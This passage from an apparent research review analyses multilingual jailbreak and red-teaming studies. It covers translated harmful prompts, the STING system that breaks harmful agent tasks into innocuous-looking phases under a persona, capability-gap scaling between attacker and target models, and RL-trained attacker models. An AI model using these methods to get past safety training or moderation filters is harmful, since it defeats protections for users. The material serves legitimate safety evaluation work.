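Native speakers checked the judge only in English, Chinese and Hindi, so it isn't clear which set of labels is more accurate. The translator may have turned vague answers into clear ones, or GPT-4o may have missed harmful content in Igbo. MM-ART translates every non-English answer before judging it, so similar shifts in the labels could raise or lower its ASR without any change in the target's behaviour.

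### When clumsy text is enough

An attack may not need to read well to succeed. Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests like the ones in its training data, and oddly worded text may resemble them less. Deng and colleagues found that machine-translated questions worked about as well as human-translated ones, and MM-ART had a higher five-turn attack success rate in every other language than in English. A tester who only wants to know whether a target has weaknesses in a language can find plenty with clumsy prompts.

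In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tried to test the effect of translationese directly. They used Google Translate to translate 385 harmful English requests into 17 other languages. They made one version by translating each request once, and a translationese version by translating it into the other language, back into English, and into the other language again.

The extra translations raised the attack success rate in languages with a moderate amount of text. It rose from 14% to 51% in Korean on Aya-Expanse-8B, a small multilingual model, and from 15% to 48% in Hindi on Llama-3.1-8B. These increases are large, but they are weak evidence that unnatural wording gets past safeguards.

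The main problem is that Ifebi and colleagues counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. Each translation could turn a harmful request into a harmless one. If "how do I steal a car" became "how do I move a car", a helpful answer would count as a successful attack. They filtered out incoherent answers, but this wouldn't remove a sensible answer to the wrong question.

They suggest instead that repeated translation made the wording *more* natural, and that this weakened the models' ability to detect harm. They didn't measure how natural the prompts were or include any written by native speakers, so the experiment can't show whether fluent or clumsy text works better.

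The results are even less informative about low-resource languages. Requests that Ifebi and colleagues translated only once already had an ASR of 97% to 100% on Llama in Yoruba, Zulu and Scottish Gaelic, which left almost no room for an increase. All three models they tested were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Akinode and colleagues found that stronger commercial models resisted most requests that were simply translated into African languages.

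Prompts that mix languages are also unusual, and they raised the average attack success rate from 14.2% in English to 30.4% on the six models that Yoo and colleagues report in detail. But Zhou and colleagues found that changing which part of a request was in another language shifted refusal rates by between almost nothing and about 14 points, depending on the model. Bilingual people often mix languages in everyday speech, so the effect isn't only due to unnatural text.

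Clumsy prompts may also become less useful as developers train against them. Deng and colleagues wrote 50 English training examples with ChatGPT's help, had it translate them into nine languages, and fine-tuned ChatGPT on all 500. The model's rate of unsafe answers to the MultiJail questions fell from 10.19% to 3.95%. Humans had translated these questions, so the protection extended beyond machine-translated wording. A tester would need stronger attacks against a model trained this way, and persuasion over several turns is one of the main options.

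The objection is therefore right about simple requests, but none of these experiments tested whether clumsy text can persuade a target over several turns.

### How laboratories and researchers make non-English tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, covers single harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model responded harmlessly 97.84% of the time overall, with little difference between the languages. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers single-turn and multi-turn safety tests in several languages and notes that the quality of the models' output varies by language.

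The seven languages in the April tests all have a lot of text online, so similar scores across them don't show how the model would behave in Igbo or Javanese. Adding low-resource languages to such a test would help only if the prompts were good. Suppose 2.2% of answers are unsafe, and a translator strips the harmful meaning from a quarter of the prompts. The measured rate would fall to about 1.6%, and hardly anyone would suspect the translation. Readers need to know who or what wrote the prompts in each language, and who checked them, to interpret such a score.

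Academic studies often describe how they checked their translations, but the checks measure different things. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used Claude Opus to translate 199 harmful prompts into five Indian languages and scored every translation with COMET-Kiwi, a program that rates translations without comparing them to a human translation. The paper notes that COMET-Kiwi measures adequacy and fluency, not whether a harmful request is still harmful. Native speakers checked a small sample for whether the requests were still harmful. *IndicSafe* warns that its translated prompts may differ subtly in meaning from the originals.

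A multi-turn pipeline is harder to check because the attacker writes new messages during the test, so nobody can review them in advance. Testers could have native speakers read a sample of finished conversations in the tested language alongside the attacker's English, and mark where the meaning changed or the tone went wrong. Reviewing only the English transcript would miss these errors.

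## Planning in English and wording in the tested language

The translator in a pipeline such as MM-ART handles one message at a time without being told the purpose of the conversation. Another option is to divide the attacker's work between two models. A planner maps out the conversation in English, and a wording model writes each message directly in the tested language. The planner doesn't need to be proficient in that language, and the wording model has less planning to do.

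For the lunch-shift request, the planner might write three steps in English: ask how the coworker's week is going, mention a dentist's appointment, and propose the swap. The wording model would write each step and read the replies in Javanese. It could detect a switch from *kowe* to *panjenengan*, but only if its Javanese were good enough to interpret the change.

### How STING works

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, built a system of this kind called STING and presented it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It tests agents, which are models that can use tools to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. STING has four components:

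- The planner, Gemini 3 Pro, writes plans in English. Each plan gives the attacker a harmless-looking character and divides the harmful task into phases.
- The wording model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, plays the character and writes the messages in the tested language.
- One judge model checks whether the target refused.
- A second judge model checks whether the target completed the current phase. Both judges are also Qwen3-Next.

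If a phase fails, the wording model reads the judge's explanation and tries again. Each plan gets up to ten turns, and STING tries up to ten plans for each test case, stopping when one succeeds.

The planner writes its plans in advance and never receives the target's replies, so the wording model has to do some planning itself when the target refuses. The wording model's instructions let it leave technical terms such as file names in English, so its messages need somewhat less of the tested language than ordinary conversation would.

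The test cases come from AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks for agents. Talokar and colleagues used 44 tasks in four versions each, for a total of 176 cases. They tested Qwen3-Next, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu.

They report two outcomes. The ASR is the share of cases in which the judge models found that the target completed every phase of at least one plan. The AgentHarm Score (AHS) gives partial credit, based on hand-written checks of the target's actions, such as whether it used the right tools in the right order. Each case gets the best score from any of its plans.

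The AHS and ASR usually agree, with a correlation of 0.96, but not always. An agent may use the right tools but get a result that doesn't complete the phase, which raises the AHS but not the ASR. It may also answer from memory without using the tools, which does the opposite.

In English, STING got some targets to do much more of the harmful work than a single request did. The AHS rose from 35.1% to 72.7% for Qwen3-Next, but only from 45.9% to 50.9% for Gemini 3 Flash.

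### Success by language

The ASR doesn't show how quickly an attack worked, since success on the tenth plan counts as much as success on the first. Talokar and colleagues therefore also estimated hazard ratios, a method from medical statistics. The hazard is the chance that the next plan will succeed if all the earlier ones have failed. The hazard ratio divides that chance by the chance in English for the same task, so a ratio of 0.5 means that each new plan is about half as likely to succeed as in English.

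The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), with the 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio in brackets. An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference from English.

| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85.2% | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| Chinese | 85.2% (0.76–1.20) | 46.6% (0.73–1.38) | 60.2% (0.84–1.29) |
| French | 89.2% (0.95–1.44) | 50.6% (0.84–1.53) | 64.2% (1.04–1.64) |
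| Ukrainian | 84.7% (0.73–1.16) | 50.6% (0.83–1.65) | 65.9% (1.11–1.79) |
| Hindi | 83.0% (0.62–0.98) | 52.8% (0.98–1.95) | 65.3% (0.94–1.58) |
| Urdu | 88.6% (0.80–1.35) | 46.6% (0.79–1.47) | 68.8% (1.18–2.08) |
| Telugu | 80.1% (0.44–0.74) | 49.4% (0.87–1.69) | 61.4% (0.72–1.37) |

Talokar and colleagues consider Urdu and Telugu the lowest-resource languages in the test. Plans succeeded less often in Telugu than in English on Qwen3-Next, but more often in Urdu than in English on Gemini 3 Flash. A new plan with a 20% chance of success in English would have a chance of roughly 9% to 15% in the Telugu case and roughly 24% to 42% in the Urdu case. The other four results for Urdu and Telugu show no clear difference from English.

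The Telugu result on Qwen3-Next also shows how trying ten plans can hide a large difference in the success rate per plan. If each plan had a 40% chance of success in English and a 20% chance in Telugu, at least one of ten plans would succeed in 99% of English cases and 89% of Telugu ones. A tester who could try only one or two plans would see a much wider gap.

The main finding is that lower-resource languages did not consistently make attacks more successful. The team had expected differences because of the earlier research on translated prompts, Tarun says in *How attackers persuade AI agents to break the rules*, an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where much of the team works.

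Language seemed to have a small effect on two of the targets. English had the lowest ASR on both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the average for the other six languages was about five points higher. Talokar and colleagues write that Urdu and Telugu appear only once among the two highest AHS results for each target, but in their appendix scores, one of the two languages is in the top two for all three targets. But most of the differences are within the margin of error, and success doesn't rise steadily as language resources get scarcer.

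The targets could follow instructions in Telugu. They scored between 73.9% and 77.3% on harmless AgentHarm tasks in Telugu, and between 76.0% and 79.2% in English, so poor comprehension is unlikely to be masking a large safety problem. The judges also seem reliable. Human annotators checked 570 refusal decisions and 260 phase decisions across the seven languages. Judges were right at least 98% of the time when they reported a refusal or a completed phase, and they missed at most 7% of the actual refusals and completed phases.

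Telugu attacks did worse on Qwen3-Next but showed no clear drop on GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Flash, although the same model wrote the Telugu messages for all three targets. Talokar and colleagues read the conversations and mainly attribute the drop to the target's imperfect use of the tools in other languages. This is probably right, but poor wording could still explain the drop if GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash are better at understanding bad Telugu.

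The attack success rate (ASR) was much higher when the researchers counted a case as successful if the attack worked in any of the seven languages. The combined ASR was 98.9% for Qwen3-Next, 77.3% for GPT-5.1 and 81.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. But this also gives the attacker up to seventy conversations per case instead of ten. The researchers did not run the English test seven times for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from the languages and how much from the extra attempts. The combined figures come from separate runs in one language each, so they don't measure attacks that switch languages between stages, which EPFL's article describes.

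Language made more difference when the researchers added a filter to the target. OpenAI's moderation system, which screened both sides of the conversation, reduced Qwen3-Next's AHS by 12.5% in English but only 2.4% in Telugu. An agent may therefore be about as safe in Telugu as in English, while its filter is much weaker in Telugu.

### Changing the language of the plans

If English plans lose something important, plans in the tested language should work better. Talokar and colleagues tested this with plans in French, Hindi and Telugu, using up to five per case. The table shows the AHS.

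| Target and language | English plans | Plans in the tested language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next, French | 67.1% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-Next, Hindi | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-Next, Telugu | 71.1% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, French | 46.3% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Hindi | 48.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Telugu | 46.6% | 44.5% |

The largest change was 2.2 points, within the margin of error of about five. If anything, the English plans did slightly better in Hindi and Telugu. A tester can therefore plan in English without an obvious loss, at least for tasks like these.

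The result is weaker evidence about whether a planner has to know the language well, because Gemini 3 Pro is a strong multilingual model and may write good plans in Telugu. The experiment also can't show whether local knowledge would improve a plan, because the researchers took the tasks from an English test set instead of writing new ones for each country.

### Weakening the models

Talokar and colleagues then replaced STING's models with weaker ones in three steps. They first used Qwen3-30B-A3B for the judges, then also for the wording model, and finally used Qwen3.5-27B for the planner. The target was always Qwen3-Next, and each case allowed up to five plans. The table shows the AHS.

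| Models replaced | English | Ukrainian | Telugu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 70.1% | 71.1% | 69.7% |
| Judges | 70.7% | 72.4% | 70.1% | 71.1% |
| Judges and wording model | 67.8% | 70.5% | 72.3% | 70.2% |
| Judges, wording model and planner | 55.7% | 60.9% | 59.8% | 58.8% |

The largest change in any language from using weaker judges and wording was an increase of 2.8 points. The second and third rows have the same judges and planner, so comparing them best isolates the effect of wording. The average fell by less than one point, and the Telugu score rose by 2.2, although it should have fallen if fluent Telugu were important here.

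Weakening the planner as well reduced the average to 58.8%, about 11 points below the previous step. The drop was almost the same in English (12.1 points) and Telugu (12.5 points), as expected if worse plans caused it rather than worse language.

To find out why Qwen3.5-27B's plans were worse than Gemini 3 Pro's, the researchers measured how often two phases of the same plan led the target to use completely different tools. This happened in 57.6% of phase pairs from Gemini's plans and 46.0% from Qwen's, although the plans were about equally long. The researchers suggest that good plans divide a task into more distinct steps.

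This explanation is plausible, but the measure doesn't predict success across languages. With Gemini 3 Pro's plans, the phases were more distinct in English (63.2%) than in Telugu (53.5%), yet the AHS was higher in Telugu. The measure also depends on which tools the target used, so it doesn't reflect the plan alone.

### How far the messages moved from English

Even if the attacks worked about equally well, the messages may have changed in meaning. Talokar and colleagues compared messages that Qwen3-Next wrote in different languages for the same phase of the same English plan. They used an embedding model to convert each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were. A score close to 1 means that the embedding model represents two messages as nearly the same.

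They also counted tokens, which gives some idea of what a poorly covered script costs an attacker.

| Language | Similarity to the English message | Tokens compared with English |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.751 | 1.32 times |
| Ukrainian | 0.734 | 1.85 times |
| Chinese | 0.727 | 0.98 times |
| Hindi | 0.696 | 2.94 times |
| Urdu | 0.656 | 2.32 times |
| Telugu | 0.509 | 4.97 times |

The Telugu messages had the lowest similarity scores against the English ones, but the embedding model may be worse at comparing Telugu with English than at comparing French with English. If so, even a perfect Telugu translation would get a low score.

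The researchers used the smallest version of Multilingual E5. In *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested how well its versions match sentences with their translations in 112 languages. The small version scored 64.2, compared with 75.7 for the large version and 81.1 for LaBSE, an older model designed for this task. But the small version was very good at searching Telugu text with Telugu questions, and scored higher in Telugu than in any of the other 15 languages tested. It may therefore be weak at matching text across languages rather than at processing Telugu.

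Other embedding models have similar trouble with Tamil, which is related to Telugu. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a study of content filters, compared English sentences with translations written by a language model. One embedding model gave an average similarity of 0.809 for Malay and 0.696 for Tamil, and another gave 0.645 for Malay and 0.351 for Tamil. The Tamil translations may have been worse than the Malay ones, but both models scored the same Tamil sentences, so the large difference between their Tamil scores must come from the models.

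The absolute scores are also hard to interpret. According to the Hugging Face documentation for *multilingual e5 base*, a larger version of the same model, scores normally fall between about 0.7 and 1.0. The Telugu average is far below this range, which could mean that the messages were very different or that the small version behaves differently. According to the same documentation, the model performs worse without a short label in front of each text, and Talokar and colleagues do not mention whether they added one.

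Another problem, unrelated to the embedding model, is that the messages were not translations of each other. Qwen3-Next wrote each one separately, with some randomness, and adapted later messages to the target's replies. Two English messages for the same phase would also differ, but the researchers did not measure by how much.

The embedding model's weakness therefore probably explains part of the Telugu drop, but these figures don't show how much. A simple check would be to have professionals translate some of the English messages into Telugu and then score the translations. If they also scored near 0.5, the low score would be weak evidence about the quality of the attacker's Telugu.

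### Does planning matter more than wording?

Talokar and colleagues conclude that the quality of the plans was the main bottleneck in their experiment. Their results give some support to the further claim that a tester with a good planner needn't worry much about the wording model's command of the language, but the experiment has several weaknesses.

No experiment paired a weak planner with the original wording model. The last step isolates the planner's effect, but only when the wording model and judges are already weak. A stronger wording model might have made some of the bad plans work, since it can rephrase a request and decide how to respond to a refusal. In that case, wording would matter more than the table suggests. Testing all four combinations of strong and weak planners and wording models would settle this.

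The replacements were also unequal. In Qwen's own comparison, the July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B is only slightly behind Qwen3-Next on multilingual tests. It scores 67.9 against 75.8 on MultiIF, which tests whether a model follows instructions in several languages, and 71.9 against 78.9 on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge. On WritingBench, a general writing test, it scores 85.5 against 87.3. Talokar and colleagues do not specify which version they used, and none of these tests gives a separate score for Telugu. Still, the two wording models were probably close in ability, so it isn't surprising that the results barely changed.

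The planner, by contrast, went from a large commercial model to an open one with 27 billion parameters. This may have been a much bigger step down in capability, so some of the 11-point drop may reflect the general capability gap between attacker and target rather than anything specific to planning.

The choice of target is another weakness. The target, Qwen3-Next, was also the original wording model, and the replacement wording model came from the same family. Models from one family probably learned from similar text, so they may make the same mistakes. Qwen3-Next might easily understand a Telugu sentence that a native speaker would find strange if it would have written the sentence the same way. It was also the easiest target to attack. GPT-5.1, which resisted more than half of the English attacks, would be a better test of whether good wording helps.

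Clear instructions may also matter more than persuasion in tool-using tasks. The target has to do something specific to complete a phase, so the message must state exactly what to do. Another experiment, in English, used versions of the tasks that named the right tools. The AHS was higher with the names for all five targets, by 8.5% on average, although the gains for individual targets were within the margin of error. An agent that is already willing to help may need only these details, even if the message is stiff or a little rude in a way the Javanese coworker would mind.

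The researchers also ran X-Teaming, an attack system designed for ordinary chatbots, on the same English tasks. On Qwen3-Next, its AHS was 27.0%, lower than the 35.1% for a single request. This suggests that succeeding in conversation and succeeding with tools require different things, so STING's results may not carry over to tests that depend on persuasion. But the comparison is not entirely fair to X-Teaming, because it used Qwen3-Next for all its roles, including planning, while STING used Gemini 3 Pro.

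The most important limitation for low-resource languages is that current models are quite good at Telugu and Urdu. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same exam questions in 29 languages. The table shows the scores of Qwen3-235B, a larger model from the same family as STING's wording model.

| Language | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| English | 73.5% |
| Urdu | 68.7% |
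| Telugu | 66.7% |
| Swahili | 56.3% |
| Zulu | 46.2% |
| Yoruba | 40.2% |
| Wolof | 26.6% |

The model scores less than seven points lower in Telugu than in English, but almost 47 points lower in Wolof, a major language of Senegal. Resource labels can be a poor guide to these gaps. Xuan and colleagues rank Telugu below both Yoruba and Wolof in available resources, yet the model does far better in Telugu. The scores measure how well a model answers exam questions. Earlier results for African languages indicate that its writing could be worse than these scores suggest.

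STING's wording model had to carry out a good plan in languages it knew reasonably well. In Wolof, it might misunderstand the target's replies or fail to express the next step. Even a good English plan would help little if the target never received a clear request.

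## Whether the attacker's ability limits what testing finds

The attackers in STING were about as capable as their targets and knew most of the tested languages fairly well. To find out how much a weak attacker limits a test, researchers have to vary the attacker's ability over a much wider range, which they have so far done only in English.

### The capability-gap curve

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers were 22 open models with between about half a billion and 72 billion parameters. The targets also included commercial models such as GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers measured each model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, an exam of difficult ten-choice questions in subjects from physics to law.

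Each attacker worked through 50 harmful requests, using up to four published attack methods. It had up to 25 attempts per request and needed only one to succeed. The researchers had first retrained the attackers not to refuse, so a poor result reflects a lack of ability. An attempt counted as a failure if the attacker didn't produce a usable prompt.

Attackers' average success rose almost linearly with their MMLU-Pro scores, with a rank correlation of at least 0.84. Models with higher scores were also harder to attack, and success fell quickly once the target's score passed the strongest attacker's score of about 0.62. Four early Llama models were much more resistant than their scores would suggest, probably because of heavy safety training.

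Panfilov and colleagues summarised this in two formulas:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(ASR) = *k* × gap + *b*

The logit of a score *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. It stretches the ends of the scale, so an improvement from 0.89 to 0.99 counts for more than one from 0.20 to 0.30. The slope *k* is how quickly success falls as the target's score rises relative to the attacker's, and *b* sets the success rate when the two models have equal scores. The researchers fitted a separate line for each target, with median values of *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79.

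These values probably mean that an attacker succeeds 69% of the time against a target of equal ability. Taken literally, they give a rate of 31%, but the minus sign is probably a matter of notation, since one of the paper's figures writes the curve with *b* subtracted instead of added. The paper's results for 27 targets support this reading. The median *b* is +0.73, and *b* is positive for 19 of the 23 targets other than the four early Llama models. A rate of 69% also fits better with the researchers' statement that attackers are highly effective against targets they match in ability.

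*b* varies widely between targets. It is −0.43 for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.80 for Qwen2.5-7B, although the two models are similar in size. An attacker as capable as its target would succeed 39% of the time against Llama and 94% of the time against Qwen. The target's training can therefore matter as much as the capability gap.

The curve also fits some targets much better than others. It accounts for 82% of the variation in attack success against Qwen2.5-32B, but only 29% against o3. Apart from the early Llama models, it fits worst for commercial reasoning models, which are the most similar to today's targets.

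### What makes a good attacker

Stronger models score higher on nearly every exam and also attack better, so almost any exam score predicts how well a model attacks. Panfilov and colleagues found that MMLU-Pro scores in the social sciences, among which they count psychology, health and philosophy, predicted attacking ability better than scores in science and mathematics. They suggest that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion.

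This is plausible, but a model can answer psychology questions correctly without being persuasive, and 22 attackers from a few model families are a small sample. If the researchers are right, attackers may lose more of their ability in low-resource languages than a general exam would suggest. A model can recall a psychology finding in any language it reads, but it needs a good command of Javanese to apply that finding tactfully in a Javanese message.

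The judge model mattered less than the attacker. The researchers tested two attackers, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B, and changed only the judge that scored their prompts during the attack. Better judges were better at picking the most promising of the 25 prompts, so the top-ranked prompt succeeded more often. But the share of requests for which at least one of the 25 prompts worked barely changed.

A tester who can check all 25 answers afterwards may therefore not need a strong judge during the attack. But this experiment used a reliable English judge for the final scoring, and a tester working in Zulu may not have a reliable judge.

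### Extending the curve to other languages

All of these tests were in English. As a thought experiment, suppose that the same curve holds in another language when each model's score in that language replaces its English score. The table shows what happens to two models that both score 0.62 in English, under both readings of *b*.

| Case | Attacker's score | Target's score | ASR if *b* = −0.79 | ASR if *b* = +0.79 |
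|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.62 | 0.62 | 31% | 69% |
| Attacker loses more | 0.40 | 0.55 | 14% | 44% |
| Both lose the same | 0.40 | 0.40 | 31% | 69% |

The test result depends on how much ability the attacker loses, relative to the target, when testing moves from English to a low-resource language. If the attacker loses more, the test finds fewer problems and the target looks safer than it would in English. If both lose the same amount, the attack success rate doesn't change, even though both models are much worse in that language than in English.

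A rougher version of this exercise can use real scores. MMLU-ProX, an exam built by Xuan and colleagues, is a translation of MMLU-Pro, so its scores are on the curve's scale. It covers Llama-3.3-70B, one of the strongest attackers in the English study, and o4-mini, one of the targets. The predictions in the last column come from o4-mini's own curve, which has *k* = 1.12 and *b* = 0.92.

| Language | Llama-3.3-70B (attacker) | o4-mini (target) | Predicted ASR |
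|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65.7% | 73.7% | 62% |
| Swahili | 49.0% | 66.9% | 52% |
| Yoruba | 31.6% | 54.9% | 46% |
| Zulu | 33.6% | 61.2% | 41% |
| Wolof | 28.5% | 24.1% | 76% |

In Zulu, the attacker's ability drops far more than the target's, and the predicted attack success rate falls by a third. The pattern is similar when GPT-4.1 is the target. Llama-3.3-70B trails it by 14 points in English and 31 in Zulu.

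The Wolof prediction is almost certainly wrong. The curve gives a high ASR because o4-mini does even worse than the attacker. But o4-mini answers only 24% of the questions correctly, and guessing would get 10%. A target that understands so little of a request is unlikely to give a useful harmful answer to it. Panfilov and colleagues intended their curve for reasonably capable targets, and a target may not be reasonably capable in every language.

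The other predictions are uncertain too. Safety training carries over to some languages better than others, so *b* might differ in Zulu even if *k* were the same. A target with weak safeguards in Zulu could be easier to attack there despite the attacker's poor Zulu.

Exam scores may also understate how much ability the attacker loses in these languages, because the results of Azime and colleagues suggest that models write African languages worse than they read them. The target has to write too, but a harmful answer in clumsy Zulu still counts as unsafe, while a clumsy attempt at persuasion may fail.

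Whether the gap between two models widens in a low-resource language can depend on how it is measured. *LAG-MMLU* (2025) tested models in Giriama, a language of the Kenyan coast. GPT-4o scored 83.6% in English and 53.2% in Giriama, while o1 scored 92.8% and 70.8%. In percentage points, o1's lead nearly doubled, from 9.2 in English to 17.6 in Giriama. On the logit scale, it fell from 0.93 to 0.76, a change within the margin of error.

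Panfilov and colleagues also tried defining the gap as the logarithm of the ratio between the two scores. This definition fitted their English results marginally better than the logit version. By this measure, o1's lead in Giriama was nearly three times its lead in English. Two definitions that work about equally well in English can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether an attacker like GPT-4o would be at a greater disadvantage in Giriama.

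Researchers could settle this by running the same attacks in several languages and fitting *k* and *b* for each language. Many of the scores they would need already exist, since Xuan and colleagues tested 36 models in 29 languages. But they would also need attack results, and no study found so far has tested enough pairs of attackers and targets in a low-resource language to fit a curve.

For now, testers should at least avoid choosing an attacker by its English score. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 outscored the 4-billion version on MMLU-ProX by 12.6 points in English and 20.5 points in Wolof. A larger attacker may therefore help more in a low-resource language than its English results suggest.

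### Is the attacker's competence a cap?

Anyanwu and colleagues write that automated attackers lack the idiom and cultural knowledge to write realistic prompts in low-resource languages, so they do worse than people where idiom and culture matter. They base this on earlier work and did not test an attacker model themselves. A stricter version of the claim would be that the attacker's command of a language always sets an upper limit on how strong a test in that language can be.

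The English results don't show a strict cap of this kind. On the curve, a weaker attacker succeeds less often, but no level of ability makes success impossible. A very large gap does come close to a practical limit, since the ASR never exceeded 20% when the gap was more than 3.5 in the target's favour. That is roughly the gap between an attacker that guesses every exam answer and a target that gets 79% right.

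A tester can also get around the attacker's weaknesses, for example by using a translator. Suppose Llama-3.3-70B wrote its attacks in English and a perfect translator turned them into Zulu. The attacker would keep its English score of 65.7%, while o4-mini would still have its Zulu score of 61.2%. The predicted ASR would rise from 41% to 76%, which is higher than in English. This figure is optimistic because real translators make mistakes, but it shows why the attacker's own Zulu needn't limit what testing finds. The attacker could also plan in English, since STING's English plans worked about as well as plans in the tested language.

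### Making more attempts

A weak attacker can also make up for poor prompts by trying more of them. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 25 attempts will almost always produce at least one success. If badly written Zulu cuts that chance to 5%, 25 attempts will still produce at least one success 72% of the time.

However, a weak attacker model tends to repeat itself, so its attempts are unlikely to be independent. A target that refused the first version of a prompt will probably refuse a near-copy. If the 25 prompts include only five distinct ones, the chance of success falls from 72% to 23%.

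Testers also can't easily predict how success grows with the number of attempts. Earlier work found that it follows a power law, a simple formula that would let testers extrapolate from a few attempts to thousands. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) studied attacks that send many altered copies of the same request to medium-sized open models, and found that no single power law fits. With enough attempts, the result depends on the hardest requests in the test set. The paper adds that there is no reason to expect the models to behave identically in other languages.

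The ASR can also hide what a weak attacker misses. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two attack methods with many settings, such as different templates. For both methods, even the best setting failed on some requests that succeeded with other settings. A developer who looked only at the best result could fix the weaknesses it revealed and leave the others in place.

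An attacker with a limited range in Zulu may have a similar problem. It could reach a respectable ASR by repeatedly finding the same few weaknesses. For a developer who wants to fix the model, this may be a worse limitation than a lower ASR.

### Attacks that don't need fluent language

Some attacks don't depend on good writing. Unnatural translated text sometimes gets past safeguards, and some automated methods use the target's internal weights to search for effective inputs, which needn't be natural text in any language. Panfilov and colleagues note that these searches usually work better than attacks written by language models. A developer can run them on its own model, but an outside tester of a commercial model normally can't because the weights are secret.

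These attacks are clear exceptions to the strict claim. If a test finds a weakness with meaningless text, the result didn't depend on how well the attacker writes Zulu. But these attacks give little evidence of how the target would respond to a fluent Zulu speaker who gradually tries to talk it into helping with a fraud. A target could resist one kind of attack and not the other, so a developer needs to test both.

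### Attackers trained for the task

Training can make a model a much better attacker without making it more capable in general. The clearest example is *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, which Nvidia researchers published in April 2026. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on about 36,000 instructions to write an attack. The reward was 1 for a prompt that succeeded against the target, 0 for a readable prompt that failed, and −0.2 for output in the wrong format.

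On the kinds of goal the model had trained on, the average ASR rose from 33.9% to 85%. On new kinds of goal, it rose only from 20.9% to 29.4%, although another version of the attacker reached 37.8%. The two sets of figures are not fully comparable, because a language model judged the familiar goals, while fixed detection programs judged most or all of the new ones with simple rules. For some new goals, the ASR was zero because the instructions had drifted away from what the detector checked for. Still, the difference suggests that much of the improvement was specific to the training goals.

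The capability-gap curve can't account for this improvement because it uses an exam score to represent attacking ability. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that the curve may fail if training turns a weak model into a strong attacker. They add that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer targets.

The Nvidia researchers didn't test whether the same training would work in Zulu or what effect the base model's language strengths have, although some of the trained model's attacks were in other languages.

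The improvement may be smaller, because reinforcement learning reinforces good prompts that the model already writes from time to time. If the attacker's Zulu is so poor that the target rarely understands a prompt, the attacker will earn few rewards to learn from. Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, scores only 17.9% on MMLU-ProX in Zulu, so Qwen3-8B probably starts with very weak Zulu. The reward also doesn't favour natural writing, so an attacker trained this way might learn that certain odd phrases work and never learn to write a convincing message.

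The untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse than those of the best trained versions. Adding a reward for diversity helped in some runs but made others collapse. Training's failure to increase diversity matters more in a language where the attacker's prompts are already repetitive.

### The case for a weaker limit

The strict claim is therefore wrong, but it is still plausible that the attacker's ability limits what testing finds when an attack depends on persuasion over several turns. Such an attack requires recognizing how the target is reacting and responding in the right tone, and none of these methods provides that skill. A translator can supply correct Zulu, but the attacker still reads the replies in English and may miss signs of suspicion. More attempts help only if some of them are convincing. Training might teach the attacker better tactics, but the attacker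 would still have to express them in Zulu.

How much poor wording weakens an attack is harder to judge. The link between social-science scores and successful attacks suggests that persuasion is important, at least in English. Marx and Dunaiski credit the success of their human translators partly to translating each message in context, which their automatic system couldn't do. But much of persuasion is deciding what to ask for and when, which an attacker can do in English. If those decisions account for most of an attack's success, poor wording may lower the success rate by only a few points.

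A direct test would use attackers whose English and Zulu abilities differ. The MMLU-ProX scores already suggest three suitable open models.

| Attacker | English | Zulu |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 71.8% | 17.9% |
| Gemma3-27B | 66.5% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.7% | 33.6% |

Each model would attack the same target in Zulu twice, once writing in Zulu and once writing in English and using the same translator. If command of the language limits the test, Qwen3-32B should do worst of the models when they write in Zulu and catch up or take the lead when they write in English. If it does about as well as the others in both cases, the attacker's Zulu matters much less than assumed in the argument for a limit. The researchers would first have to remove the attackers' tendency to refuse, as Panfilov and colleagues did, because a model that refuses more often in English than in Zulu would distort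 the comparison.

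## Native speakers compared with machine-translated attacks

Having native speakers write the attacks is another way to test how much language matters. Marx and Dunaiski, of Stellenbosch University in South Africa, did this in May 2026 for Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. They replayed machine-translated attacks to commercial models, then had native speakers attack some of the same models. The native speakers usually succeeded more often, and Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor in low-resource languages. Their English results, which involved no translation, give good reason to doubt this conclusion.

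### The machine-translated attacks

The single questions came from MultiJail, and the conversations came from a collection of 537 successful attacks that people had written in English. Marx and Dunaiski translated both with Google Translate and used back-translation to score how well each translation preserved the original. They kept only prompts that scored more than one standard deviation above their language's average on three measures, which left 47 questions and 55 conversations. The attacks therefore used unusually good translations, and typical ones would probably have done worse.

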